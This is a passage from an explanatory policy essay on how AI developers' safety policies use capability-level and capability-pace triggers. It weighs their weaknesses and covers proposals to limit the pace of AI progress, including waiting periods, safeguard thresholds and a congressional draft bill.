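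Public release dates can mislead even when nobody is trying to game them. On 30 November Anthropic announced that it had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up, according to Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. During such a pause, a trigger based on public releases would record no progress, however much the company's internal models improved.

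Changes in testing can also distort the measured pace. Better software tools or more computing time per problem may help newer models more than older ones, making recent progress look faster. Adding harder benchmarks to the index could also change the slope. Anterola and colleagues cite evidence that the slope depends little on which benchmarks are included, but they want each addition checked.

All three companies' triggers require AI to have contributed to the acceleration, which is harder to establish with public data. The strongest evidence is private, as it was in METR's assessment of Anthropic. Anterola and colleagues suggest checking whether scores on AI research tasks have also accelerated, and whether growth in computing power could explain the change. Neither check would separate AI's contribution from the effects of hiring more people or using a better training method.

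They also suggest that the cause may not matter, because faster progress leaves defenders less time whether it comes from AI, money or a clever idea. This is persuasive for responses such as more frequent testing. The cause matters more for a decision to stop development, because acceleration that comes from AI can lead to further acceleration, while a new training method may speed up progress only for a while. Forethought's temporary pause is a sensible way to handle the uncertainty because it begins before anyone has established the cause, though much would be lost if the acceleration turned out to be harmless.

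The most serious weakness of a pace trigger is that steady progress never sets it off. If a capability score rises by 15 points every year, the ratio of the current pace to the earlier pace stays at one while models go from harmless to dangerous. No change of pace was necessary for a model to reach OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity. Anthropic's July revision explicitly excludes constant progress, even when AI keeps it from slowing.

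### Using both kinds

Level and pace triggers fail in different situations.

| Situation | Level trigger | Pace trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Steady progress brings models to a dangerous ability | Fires | Does not fire |
| Progress doubles in speed while models are far from danger | Does not fire | Fires |
| Progress doubles in speed after models have passed the top level | Already on | Fires |
| One harmful skill jumps while general scores stay on trend | Fires, if a test covers the skill | Does not fire |

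Anthropic, OpenAI and Forethought each pair a measure of pace with a measure of what AI can do, and either one is enough to set off the trigger. This raises the chance of catching a real change but also the chance of a false alarm. Requiring both would reduce false alarms but would miss every case in the table where only one fires.

A rule can also combine level and pace in a single quantity, the time left before models become dangerous. If $C$ is the current score on a test of some harmful skill, $D$ the score at which the skill becomes dangerous and $r$ the pace of improvement, then

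$$\text{time left} = \frac{D - C}{r}.$$

Suppose models are 30 points below the dangerous score, $D$, and safeguards take 18 months to build. At 15 points a year, two years remain, and the developer has six months to spare. At 30 points a year, one year remains, and the safeguards will be six months late. The level is the same in both cases, and someone who watched only the level would see no reason to hurry. A trigger that fires when the time left falls below the time needed to prepare would fire in the second case but not yet in the first. However, $D$ is hard to choose because nobody knows exactly which score makes a model dangerous.

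The pace of progress can also determine how often companies test their models. Under its 2024 policy, Anthropic had to do a full assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) or after six months of other improvements, so faster growth in effective compute brought the next assessment forward. The current policy requires a risk report every three to six months, plus an extra analysis for a significantly more capable model. If progress has become twice as fast, a six-month gap between reports covers as much change as a year used to.

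### Proposals to limit the pace

Some proposals from late 2026 would restrict how fast AI improves, whether or not a trigger has fired. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Dario Amodei proposed a legal waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help build the next one. The proposal targets the feedback loop in which each model speeds up work on its successor. Researchers could keep using older models in the meantime, and Amodei opposes a general pause.

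The waiting period might slow research only slightly. Suppose a company produces a new generation every six months, and each new model raises the speed of research by 20%. A 90-day wait would withhold that gain for half of each cycle, making research about 8% slower overall. The wait would help more by giving time to test each model before it influences its successors. Sixty days may be too short for a thorough outside assessment, given that METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic. Regulators would also have to define "much stronger", which again requires measuring the gap between two models whose scores are each uncertain by several points.

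In *People must remain in control of the future*, published by OpenAI on 30 November, company leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman propose level-based limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) reports that developers would have to show adequate safeguards at each of a series of thresholds before going further. This would indirectly control the pace, because capabilities could advance only as fast as the safeguards. A series of thresholds also avoids the problem of a scale on which models have already passed the top level.

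The proposal leaves the exact thresholds open. It would measure progress partly by *perplexity*, a continuous measure of how well a model predicts text, which different companies could calculate in the same way on the same text. But perplexity mostly reflects the first stage of training, when a model learns from large amounts of text, and could miss gains from later reinforcement learning. The acceleration of OpenAI's models in 2024 followed reinforcement learning, so perplexity should be only one of several measures, as OpenAI proposes.

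OpenAI has also endorsed pacing through joint action by companies and government intervention. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* promises concrete policy proposals on this but does not yet give them.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026) reports that a discussion draft in the US Congress, the SAFE AI Act, would let the government require limits on how fast AI capabilities grow. Enforcing such a limit would require the same measurements as a pace trigger, with the same uncertainty about scores and baselines. The draft would also place government evaluators inside AI companies. They could see when a model first became available to staff, so companies could not hide progress by delaying a release. But most of the draft's measures would start only 18 months after it became law. In that time, a company moving at 1.9 times the old pace would make progress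 that used to take nearly three years.
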